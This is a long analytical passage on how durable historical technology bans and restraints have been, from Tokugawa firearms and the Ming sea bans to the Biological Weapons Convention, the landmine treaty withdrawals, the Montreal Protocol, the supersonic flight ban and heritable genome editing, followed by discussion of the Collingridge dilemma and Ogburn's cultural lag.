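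Tokugawa Japan licensed guns rather than banning them. Domains kept registers of the guns, and villages decided who could be trusted with one. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep using his gun for another year and was refused because the village thought him selfish. Gunsmiths made far fewer guns from the late seventeenth century, when the country was at peace and the shogunate controlled production. That control may well have held back improvements, but people never stopped using guns.

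Japan has prohibited most civilian guns since 1946, when the Allied Occupation pressed the government to adopt a ban. Later laws have kept it in place, with exceptions such as licensed hunting guns. One of the longest bans on Kelly's chart may never have happened, yet the chart could not include this real one because it had not ended when his book appeared, 64 years after it began.

The Ming dynasty imposed several separate restrictions, and it ruled for only 276 years, less than the three centuries Kelly gives. In 1371 the first Ming emperor proclaimed that "not a single plank is allowed out to sea". According to *Isolation Neglect and Decay* (2019), an emperor who reigned from 1457 to 1464 banned people in two coastal regions from building ocean-going ships privately. Another emperor closed the whole coast in 1525, and his policy ended when he died in 1567.

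These edicts restricted private sailing and trade more than shipbuilding. In the early fifteenth century the court sent enormous fleets across the Indian Ocean while forbidding its subjects to go to sea. After ending those voyages, it relaxed the rules for some coastal fishermen. Sandberg points out that the policy was meant to suppress piracy and insurgency, that it was also tied to the politics of tributary trade, and that its purpose and severity kept changing. The edicts are hard to count as one ban on one technology, or to give a single length.

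The Ottoman ban on printing, another standard example, probably never existed. Writers usually say that two sultans, Bayezid II in 1485 and Selim I in 1515, forbade Muslims to print in Arabic script. Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the story to an early modern European rumour that Ottomans took up in the nineteenth century and historians repeated in the twentieth. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she argues that European scholars wanted to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the claims unfounded.

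Other evidence fits this explanation better than it fits a ban. *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* (Leber 2025) reports that in 1588 Sultan Murad III explicitly allowed two Italian merchants to import books printed in Arabic. A decree of 1727 went further and listed ten benefits of printing. Yet according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts began in earnest only in the nineteenth century. If official approval made so little difference, a ban need not have caused the earlier absence of presses.

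According to Maas, people in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The fear of losing an investment was apparently enough to deter them without any enforcement.

These corrections leave fewer examples of bans that lasted for centuries, and so less precedent for a permanent one. But they also weaken Kelly's claim that bans have become shorter, because that claim depends on the early bans having been long.

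### Technologies that people left alone

Maas collects cases of technologies that people could have pursued but did not. Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet, and the United States gave up a scheme to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect its radio communications.

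He thinks people underestimate how common such cases are. People remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that failed, but a weapon that was designed and never built gets little mention, if anyone documented it at all. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked, and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

But that assumption is sometimes right. Maas accepts that some decision-makers gave up on a technology because they thought it unworkable or redundant. Such cases show that development isn't inevitable, but not that a society can hold back from something it badly wants. Maas's list also includes a 250-year Tokugawa firearms ban, the same doubtful history that Kelly uses to support nearly the opposite conclusion.

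AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. The project tries to exclude technologies that were not worth having. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has examined three cases. The estimates of what people gave up come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

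| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the climate | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups, which stopped experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Bans in some countries, costly safety rules in others |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Medical ethics, enforced by review boards |

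Only a small part of this restraint came from bans. Italy banned nuclear power, but in the United States safety regulation raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Geoengineering was never explicitly illegal. Review boards can refuse a trial, and AI Impacts suggests they have an incentive to, because people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

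The nuclear case also shows how a restriction might become easier to maintain over time. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Nuclear power stayed expensive, which left little incentive to build more of it. A ban may therefore stall a technology that gets cheaper mostly through use. The argument that forbidden technologies keep getting cheaper applies mainly to those that improve through research elsewhere.

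The restraint on geoengineering was more fragile. Scientists treated the subject as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Opponents have still stopped outdoor experiments. A small research community can apparently maintain a norm for decades without any law, but one respected member can badly damage it.

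AI Impacts says its biggest doubt is whether any particular person or company would have collected these sums. Earlier COVID-19 vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by selling them two months sooner. Cleaner air from nuclear plants benefits everyone a little, but no power company can charge for it. AI Impacts is unsure whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. If it was closer to $10 billion, the cases are weaker evidence of how people would treat a technology that could make its owner a fortune.

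In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger adds cases such as the use of nuclear explosions in construction and the cloning of effective soldiers. He estimates that most of the historical evidence concerns worldwide pauses of about 50 years. He considers this evidence useful for judging a pause of 100 years, but much less useful for judging one of 1,000. Several of these pauses have not ended, so for them 50 years is only the time they have lasted so far.

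If three restrictions have each lasted 50 years, that is 150 ban-years without one ending. If each restriction had a constant 2% risk of ending per year, all three would last that long only about 5% of the time, so the true risk would probably be lower. But AI Impacts chose its cases because people had not gone ahead with the technology, so restrictions that collapsed early had little chance of being included. This makes the calculation a poor guide to how long a new restriction would last.

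Kelly's chart has the opposite bias, since it leaves out every ban that survived. To estimate the risk of a ban ending properly, a researcher would have to list all the bans adopted in some period, including the forgotten ones, and follow each until it ended or to the present day. Treaties would be the easiest place to start because states record when they join and withdraw. But those dates can mislead, because a state can break a treaty without withdrawing, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons.

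### When bans tend to hold

Sandberg compares successful bans with failed ones to find common factors, but does not try to estimate how long bans last. In his view, a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment or its use is obvious, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor and have strong incentives to do so, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved.

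In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls. Encryption is only an algorithm, which anyone can copy and send abroad, and growing trade over the internet made the controls largely useless. Online gambling also needs little equipment and attracts many customers, but in 2006 Congress barred American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Some people found ways around this, but a gambling market aimed at Americans did not grow. The two technologies were about equally hard to detect, and the main difference was that gamblers needed banks to process their payments.

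The table applies Sandberg's conditions to four cases. The yes-or-no entries are rough judgements.

| Restriction | Large, visible equipment | Weak demand | Few points of control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption exports, 1990s | No | No | No | Largely failed |
| US payments to gambling sites, 2006 | No | No | Yes | Limited the market |
| Human reproductive cloning | No | Yes | No | Held |
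| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No | Slowed it |

On this reading, a ban may need only one of the three conditions to have some effect. Four cases are too few to establish that, and Sandberg drew his conditions from these same cases, so they are not an independent test. The condition about demand is also nearly true by definition, because a ban on something nobody wants has little to prevent.

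Whether a ban succeeded also depends on what its supporters wanted from it. Sandberg lists Canada's ban on margarine among the less successful attempts, but it lasted 63 years, longer than most of the pauses Heninger describes, and the dairy industry that lobbied for it may have been satisfied with that.

A restriction can have effects even after it ends. Since 1952, US law has let officials impose secrecy orders on patents they think would harm national security. Sandberg reports that these orders seem to have kept inventions out of public hands, and that they reduced later invention and commercial use even where officials had lifted them.

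None of the bans he examined was completely effective. He expects that someone will eventually develop deadly technologies that need little equipment, regardless of the law. His conditions can also change while a ban is in force. Smaller and cheaper equipment would make a nuclear programme harder to detect, a profitable use for cloning would create demand, and a way to pay without a bank would reopen the gambling market.

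## Case histories of bans that held, eroded or were repealed

Six bans from the past 55 years have left enough official records to trace each from its adoption to late 2026. They cover biological weapons, landmines, blinding lasers, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, supersonic airliners, and the cloning or genetic editing of humans. None has lasted as long as Canada's margarine ban, but several have already faced the changes in demand and equipment that Sandberg's conditions suggest would test them.

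### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members may never develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether a culture is illegal therefore depends on how its owner intends to use it, which an inspector could have trouble determining.

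The treaty provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. The United States had less reason to cheat. President Nixon had ended its biological weapons programme in November 1969. By then the country already had nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and cheap germ weapons seemed likely to help poorer enemies more than Americans.

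The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its weapons programme. In the early 1970s its leaders created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists improved the banned weapons by using new genetic engineering methods to make germs that resist antibiotics. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western experts argued over that explanation for more than a decade.

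In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their abandoned sites in 1991. The treaty had no inspections, so the United States had had no good way to show that it was complying.

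Diplomats spent 1995 to 2001 drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose defence and commercial secrets. A new working group took up compliance in 2022, but the treaty still has no inspectorate. AI Impacts counts the treaties and taboo against biological weapons among the strongest there are, and notes that no country openly has a programme. In 2024 the US State Department nonetheless judged that Russia and North Korea had secret programmes, though both countries deny it.

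No government has publicly defended the weapons in half a century, but one of the treaty's founders violated it on an industrial scale for much of that time. The treaty may have discouraged smaller states, but that founder wanted the technology most, and the treaty did not delay its development there.

### The anti-personnel mine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits making, using, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines, which explode when a victim triggers them. Members must also destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined ground within ten, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by campaign groups. Governments report on their own stocks and clearance, and the campaigners check what they can. Use is hard to hide for long because the mines stay in the ground and injure people.

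Armies like anti-personnel mines because they are a cheap way to slow soldiers along a long border. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, arguing that it needed the mines on the Korean peninsula, but it still followed much of the ban. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that after the 1990s it made no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024.

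No member left the landmine ban treaty in its first 26 years. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would recommend withdrawal. They said that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's prime minister announced a similar plan in April. All five countries gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August, which started a six-month wait before their withdrawals could take effect.

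The Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, gave 10 January 2026 as the date for Finland and 20 February for Poland. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that leaving needlessly endangers civilians. At the members' annual meeting in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the five countries' fears, while others denied that any military use could justify the harm mines cause.

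In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. The members rejected this in December. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country at war cannot withdraw until the fighting ends. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia also sent formal objections to the UN, according to NPA's *States Parties Affirm*.

A speaker in UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) explained that the other five could leave lawfully because they were at peace. The rule keeps members from dropping the ban when mines are most tempting. But it also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave before it knows whether the war will come.

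The exits also show how a long period without withdrawals can mislead. Members' years in the treaty added up to more than 3,500 without a withdrawal, so the yearly risk of any one member leaving looked far below one in a thousand. Five then gave notice within eight weeks. The record was a poor guide because the members' decisions were not independent, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine raised the risk for several of its neighbours at once.

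A changed threat alone was not enough to make a country leave the treaty. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in and objected to Ukraine's suspension. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, long after most of Europe, which suggests they were never as sure of the ban.

The United States also loosened its limits on mines on 2 December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy. His memo allows American forces to use mines anywhere in the world and lets commanders decide when to lay "non-persistent" ones, which the treaty also forbids.

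By November 2026, 162 countries belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, including Lebanon, which had joined recently. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports the campaigners' latest survey, which counted 6,929 people killed or hurt by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025. About half were in Myanmar and Syria, which had never joined. Withdrawals from the treaty cannot explain the total, because none took effect until the last days of that year. The survey found new mine use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in 12 countries. Of those five governments, the treaty binds only Ukraine's.

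### The protocol on blinding lasers

In the mid-1990s a Chinese company was offering a laser that could damage soldiers' eyes from kilometres away, and the US Army was developing one that fitted on a rifle. The International Committee of the Red Cross and several governments pressed for a ban before either reached a battlefield. States adopted one on 13 October 1995 as a protocol to an older convention on inhumane weapons, and it took effect on 30 July 1998. Sandberg quotes the Red Cross's view that no weapon of military interest had been banned before its use in battle since exploding bullets in 1868.

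The protocol forbids members to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not forbid research, production or ownership, and it does not cover lasers that blind someone by accident while doing another job, such as measuring the distance to a target or disabling a camera. The protocol counts blindness as permanent only if the loss of sight is beyond recovery and leaves a person seeing worse than 20/200 in both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from an object that a person with normal sight can make out at 200 feet.

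No agency checks whether members comply with the protocol on blinding laser weapons. Doctors would be the most likely to discover a breach, because lasers leave retinal burns that are hard to explain otherwise. Sandberg finds that states have largely supported the protocol and that interest in the weapons appears low, although some states have developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily or blind sensors, which may partly circumvent the ban.

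The Hague declaration on dropping bombs from balloons also restricted only the use of a new weapon, and air forces ignored it within a generation. The laser protocol is now 28 years old and has held up better, probably because it restricts so little. An army that gives up permanent blinding can still use lasers for every other purpose, and can still shoot the soldiers it may not blind. Air forces had no comparable substitute for aircraft. Several armies are now building powerful lasers to destroy drones. These could blind people nearby without breaking the protocol, and so may cause much of the harm it was meant to prevent.

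### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and industrial cleaning. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, at first required countries only to halve production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban. Rich countries ended production in 1996 and developing countries in 2010, with exemptions for a few uses such as asthma inhalers.

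CFCs could be replaced because customers wanted cold food and warm buildings, and few cared which gas was involved. But the substitutes still had to be developed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had stopped looking for them around 1980, when it expected little further regulation. It resumed the search in 1986, as an international agreement became likely, and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The prospect of a ban gave companies a reason to develop alternatives, which then made the ban easy to keep. The usual explanation, that the ban worked because alternatives existed, therefore has the order partly backwards.

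The protocol's drafters also discouraged countries from staying outside by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. A country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. Richer members pay into a fund that helps poorer ones change their equipment. Every UN member state has joined.

Detecting violations of the CFC ban relies partly on governments' reports of what they make and trade. But CFCs last for decades and mix through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can check global emissions using instruments on remote mountains and islands. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other scientists traced much of the rise to two provinces in eastern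 China, where foam makers had resumed using the gas because it was cheap. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

Like the Soviet weapons programme, this violation was secret, but outsiders noticed it within about six years and it ended soon afterwards. The violators were also weaker, since they were small manufacturers saving money on an ingredient and their own government had no reason to protect them. A few years of illegal production did limited damage to the ozone layer, which supports Bostrom's view that a ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough here.

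One group of early substitutes also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did, and its successors turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which the protocol's members agreed in 2016 to reduce. In 2022 the protocol's scientific panel expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition in about 2066. This ban comes closest to being permanent in the most ambitious sense, because most users would not return to CFCs if governments repealed it, although the foam makers show that a few would.

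### The US ban on supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves that people below hear as a crack like thunder. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested the effect on the public in the 1960s and 1970s, and the backlash led to a ban. Since 1973, civil aircraft have needed special authorisation to fly faster than sound over the United States. The FAA proposed repealing the ban in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which also recounts this history.

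In 1973, regulators banned supersonic speeds to stop sonic booms. They did not limit the booms directly because researchers could not tell them how strong a boom people would accept, and nobody could reliably monitor or control one. They allowed exemptions for testing, partly so that future aircraft could show that supersonic flight was possible without a boom on the ground.

The ban had little effect on Americans at first. Congress had already cut off funding for a US supersonic airliner in 1971, and the Anglo-French Concorde flew mainly over the Atlantic. The ban was also easy to enforce, because people on the ground would hear any violation. Writing rules for quieter supersonic aircraft was much harder. The agency asked for information in 1986, proposed noise limits for take-off and landing in 1990, and withdrew them in 1994 because it needed more research. It proposed new limits in 2020,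 then turned to international talks. The ban lasted partly because regulators had no agreed standard to replace it.

By then pilots had a quieter way to fly faster than sound, called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air where airliners cruise. If an aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound, at the right height and in suitable weather, its shock waves bend back upwards before they reach the ground. People below hear at most a low rumble, no louder than background street noise. NASA measured the effect, and Boom Supersonic demonstrated it on 10 February 2025 under one of the FAA's exemptions.

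President Trump ordered the FAA on 6 June 2025 to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The order gave the agency 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *US Paves Way for Supersonic Jets to Zoom Over Land Again*, but it did not announce its proposal until 30 June 2026, almost seven months late. Under the proposal, an operator would have to show that the pressure change at the surface never exceeds 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with close to 2 for Concorde's boom. Even NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft shaped to soften the boom, would need an exemption if it exceeded the limit.

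The 1973 ban was still in force on 25 August 2026, when the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reviewed the rules. Public comment on the proposal had closed eight days earlier, but the proposal was still pending. The House of Representatives had passed a bill with much the same aim in March, and it was awaiting action in the Senate, according to the trade publication AIN (2026). Manufacturers also need noise standards for take-off and landing before they can certify an airliner. The FAA aims to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027.

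The proposal would lift the ban on supersonic speed but keep the ban on booms, so the people the original rule protected should lose little if the limit works as intended, which is unusual for a repeal. This outcome also depends on airlines accepting the modest speeds that Mach cutoff allows. If they later want to fly as fast as Concorde did, they will have reason to press for a looser limit.

It is harder to tell whether the ban helped or hindered quiet flight. The FAA now calls a complete ban an unnecessary restraint on the industry, but it is writing under presidential orders to repeal the ban, and the eight listening sessions it held in August 2025 were with manufacturers and trade associations. The speed limit gave designers no commercial reason to build a quieter aircraft, because flying a quiet one above the limit was as illegal as flying a loud one. A noise limit would have given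 them a reason, but in 1973 nobody knew where to set one. The exemptions partly solved this problem by letting engineers learn about the technology while the public continued to live without it.

### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

In February 1997, Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Within a year the Council of Europe had opened for signature a protocol that prohibits human cloning. Many countries passed their own laws, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States still has no federal statute on the subject, although several states have laws on it.

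Few people have tried to break these rules. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced evidence. Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys, which removed some doubt that the method could work in primates, yet no rush to clone people followed. This fits Sandberg's explanation that the ban holds because demand is low. But most pregnancies in cloning experiments fail, so some of the apparent lack of interest may be fear of an unsafe procedure.

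Editing an embryo's genes may have wider appeal, since it could give parents a child without an inherited disease. Such editing is banned in the United States, across Europe and in much of the world (Flinn, 2025, *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*). The American ban, however, depends on a clause that Congress must renew each year. Since December 2015, Congress has included it in yearly spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban's opponents would not need to win a repeal vote, because the clause lapses if Congress leaves it out.

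China restricted heritable genome editing only through official guidelines, which the biophysicist He Jiankui ignored. At a summit in Hong Kong in November 2018, he said that twin girls, Lulu and Nana, had been born after his team edited their genomes to resist HIV. A third edited child was born later. *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) recounts the case as background to the latest calls for a halt. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China has since made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo.

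No regulator detected the pregnancies. A journalist found the trial's registration a few days before the summit, and He Jiankui had planned to announce the births anyway because he expected acclaim. Punishment came quickly because he had published the evidence himself. A private clinic whose customers wanted discretion would not be seeking acclaim, and neither the parents nor the child would look any different.

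For several years afterwards, the main pressure on the ban came from research. Then investors became interested. In 2025 reporters identified three American startups considering creating gene-edited babies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive (Undark, 2026). Manhattan Genomics and Preventive had not disclosed which diseases they would target, but suggested that they would use newer tools than He had used (Palmgren, 2025, *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*). Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026.

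The three scientific and industry bodies that called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 were responding to this commercial interest as well as to the science. ISCT (2025) cited the lack of evidence that editing is safe, the lack of ethical agreement, the small number of patients who would need it, and the rapid progress of other treatments. Parents at risk of passing on a disease can usually have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, and medical demand will stay small if this remains true. Demand for improving healthy children could be far larger, and embryo testing offers much less to parents who want that.

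In June 2026 the cell biologist Paul Knoepfler also called for a temporary moratorium, in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026). He was responding to work at Columbia University on base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Safer methods would weaken the most widely accepted reason for the bans, which is risk, but would not answer people who think it wrong to alter future generations.

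A ten-year moratorium would add a restraint in countries that have no law against editing. In Europe, where the existing bans have no end date, it would be weaker than current law and might encourage people to think of 2035 as the year when editing becomes acceptable.

### Comparing the causes of erosion

| Ban | Main source of pressure | How a breach comes to light | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
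| Biological weapons | Secret violation | Defectors, accidents | In force, without inspectors |
| Anti-personnel mines | A changed threat | Mines and victims | Binds 162 states; five have left |
| Blinding lasers | Little so far | Eye injuries | In force |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Secret violation, soon reversed | Measurements of the air | In force; most demand has gone |
| Supersonic flight over land | A quieter way to fly | Anyone below hears it | In force; repeal proposed |
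| Human reproductive cloning | Little so far | Public claims, genetic tests | Banned in many countries |
| Heritable genome editing | New demand, better methods | Mostly the offender's own publicity | Banned in many countries; companies interested |

The reason a ban ends affects how much of its purpose survives. The supersonic ban is ending because engineers found a version of the technology that avoids the original harm, and the replacement rule would still forbid that harm. The countries that left the mine treaty are reviving the same kind of weapon, with the same danger to civilians, because they now fear something else more. Someone who supported both bans could welcome the first change but would regret the second, even though a table of dates would list both as endings.

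Much of the difference between the two secret violations came from how easy they were to detect. Anyone with good instruments can measure CFCs in the air, whereas the Soviet programme stayed inside guarded buildings. It also mattered whether anyone had power over the violator. The Chinese government could shut down the country's foam factories, but no authority could have made the Soviet government close Biopreparat, even if inspectors had found it in 1975. Better monitoring would have alerted other countries sooner, but they would still have had to decide how to respond.

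A treaty's membership count can overstate its strength. The mine ban still covers more than four-fifths of the world's countries, but most of them have no hostile army on their border and give up little by belonging. Russia, which lays mines on a large scale, never joined. If countries were weighted by how much they want mines, the ban's coverage would look much lower. The same caution applies to the laser protocol, whose members have had little desire for the weapons it bans.

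It is difficult to tell whether the bans on blinding laser weapons and human reproductive cloning have lasted because nobody wanted the technology, or whether people lost interest because the bans made it disreputable and unprofitable. The Montreal Protocol shows that a ban can change what companies want. There is no equally clear evidence for cloning, where laws were passed before anyone could have built a business.

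These six cases were chosen because their outcomes differed and they left good records, so they cannot show how often bans fail or which cause of failure is most common. None of the bans has lasted 60 years. None of them involved a technology that would have given its owner both great wealth and a decisive military advantage, so the cases provide little evidence about how a ban on such a technology would fare.

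Case histories can include only the violations that someone discovered. If Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had not collapsed, the Biological Weapons Convention might still be considered one of the most successful bans.

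## What changes when a technology arrives later

If a ban holds for 20 years and then ends, people have avoided the technology's harms and gone without its benefits for that time. Whether they are also better prepared depends on what they could learn or build in the meantime. Researchers can work out some dangers in advance, but they discover others only once people use the technology.

### The Collingridge dilemma

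David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that by the time a technology's harms are clear enough to justify changing it, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts one of Collingridge's cases, the car. In 1908 it was still easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Seventy years later anyone could see these effects, but so many other technologies had come to depend on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

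People worried about cars in 1908, but mostly not about the harms that came later. On 29 July that year the House of Lords debated the dust that cars threw over roadside cottages. Hansard (1908) records three remedies that a Royal Commission had considered: altering the cars, treating the roads and regulating speed. The dust was a real harm, but it gave people little idea of the other harms cars would cause.

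Lead in petrol fits the dilemma less well. Refiners added it to stop engines knocking. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee) reports that many experts warned of the likely damage to health at a one-day American hearing in 1925. Regulators had this warning while the additive was still easy to stop. Engines and fuels then developed together from the 1920s to the 1970s, according to the US Department of Energy (2018). So when the government ordered a reduction in 1973, carmakers had spent decades designing engines for high-octane petrol.

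Half a century of use did not settle the argument about leaded petrol. McEvoy (1979), in *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, a thesis that Collingridge supervised, still described governments as deciding about lead in gross ignorance. He warned that if they waited for proof, the damage to children's development might be irreversible, and he suggested treating the cost of a cheap reduction in lead as an insurance premium. An official British report in 1980 was still reassuring, according to Sutton's history of leaded petrol in *Chemistry World*. Lead slightly lowered the abilities of a great many children, an effect that no parent or doctor could see in a single child.

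### Keeping technologies correctable

Collingridge proposed choosing technologies that are easy to correct, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think could solve the dilemma. By his test, which Croy quotes, people should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and its costs should be small and easy to eliminate. This favours many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs, and keeping several alternatives available.

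Genus and Stirling list the technologies Collingridge thought failed the test, including nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. These technologies took years to build, tied up a lot of capital and needed specialised infrastructure. Collingridge also described how planners can trap themselves. Energy companies built extra power stations in case demand grew, consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more, and the growth then seemed to confirm the forecasts.

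Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that developers have to decide how much to buy when they know least about the mistakes they will make. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. If forecasting is as hopeless as Collingridge thought, developers cannot tell which precautions are worth paying for. Croy, however, thinks forecasting is often partly possible. For instance, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of a petrol car in 1908. He asks only that developers include some correctable options among those they pursue.

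Governments have since controlled new technologies better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that they succeeded with many because the harm came through means regulators already understood, such as smoke or toxic waste. Nuclear power and aviation are complex, but their risks are concentrated in relatively few facilities or standardised designs, where operators can build in several layers of protection. Collingridge considered nuclear power the worst case of his dilemma, but the article puts the projected cancer deaths from the Chernobyl accident at about 4,000, compared with 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone.

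The same article concedes that regulation usually came late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up. Late regulation works only if the damage is reversible and does not arrive as a sudden collapse. For most products, Collingridge's remedy therefore supports introducing them gradually in a form that people can change, rather than banning them. The self-copying machines that Joy feared would fail Collingridge's test because nobody could recall them after the first release.

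### Why laws lag behind machines

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the interval between a change in material conditions, such as new machinery, and the matching change in laws and customs. His most detailed example was compensation for injured workers. He judged that by 1850–70 American industry was injuring enough people to justify automatic payments. But workers still had to sue their employers, who could often escape liability by blaming another employee or arguing that the injured worker had accepted the risk. Most industrial states did not have compensation laws until about 1915, half a century later.

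Ogburn estimated that about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents in the United States between 1870 and 1910, assuming the accident rates of the 1910s applied throughout. Compensation laws might have prevented some of these deaths by giving employers a financial reason to make work safer. Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884, so Americans did not have to invent the idea. Ogburn blamed the delay on practical obstacles, such as state legislatures that met only every two years, and on the fact that the people who needed the change were not those who would pay for it.

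If American factories had arrived 20 years later and the compensation laws had still come in 1915, the dangerous interval would have shrunk from 50 years to 30. But if lawmakers acted only because accidents had been accumulating for 50 years, the delay would have pushed the laws to 1935 and left the interval at 50 years. Ogburn's history probably falls between these two cases, because American reformers could copy foreign laws but also needed American injuries to win support.

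A ban may give institutions time to catch up, but they can use that time only if people are willing to act on harms that nobody around them has suffered yet.

The length of a lag also depends on who measures it, because someone has to decide when a law should have changed. An employer in 1870 might have denied that any change was needed. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that critics attacked cultural lag as subjective, and suggests that the idea survived because it let social scientists appear impartial while taking sides.

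### Delay before use and slow spread after it

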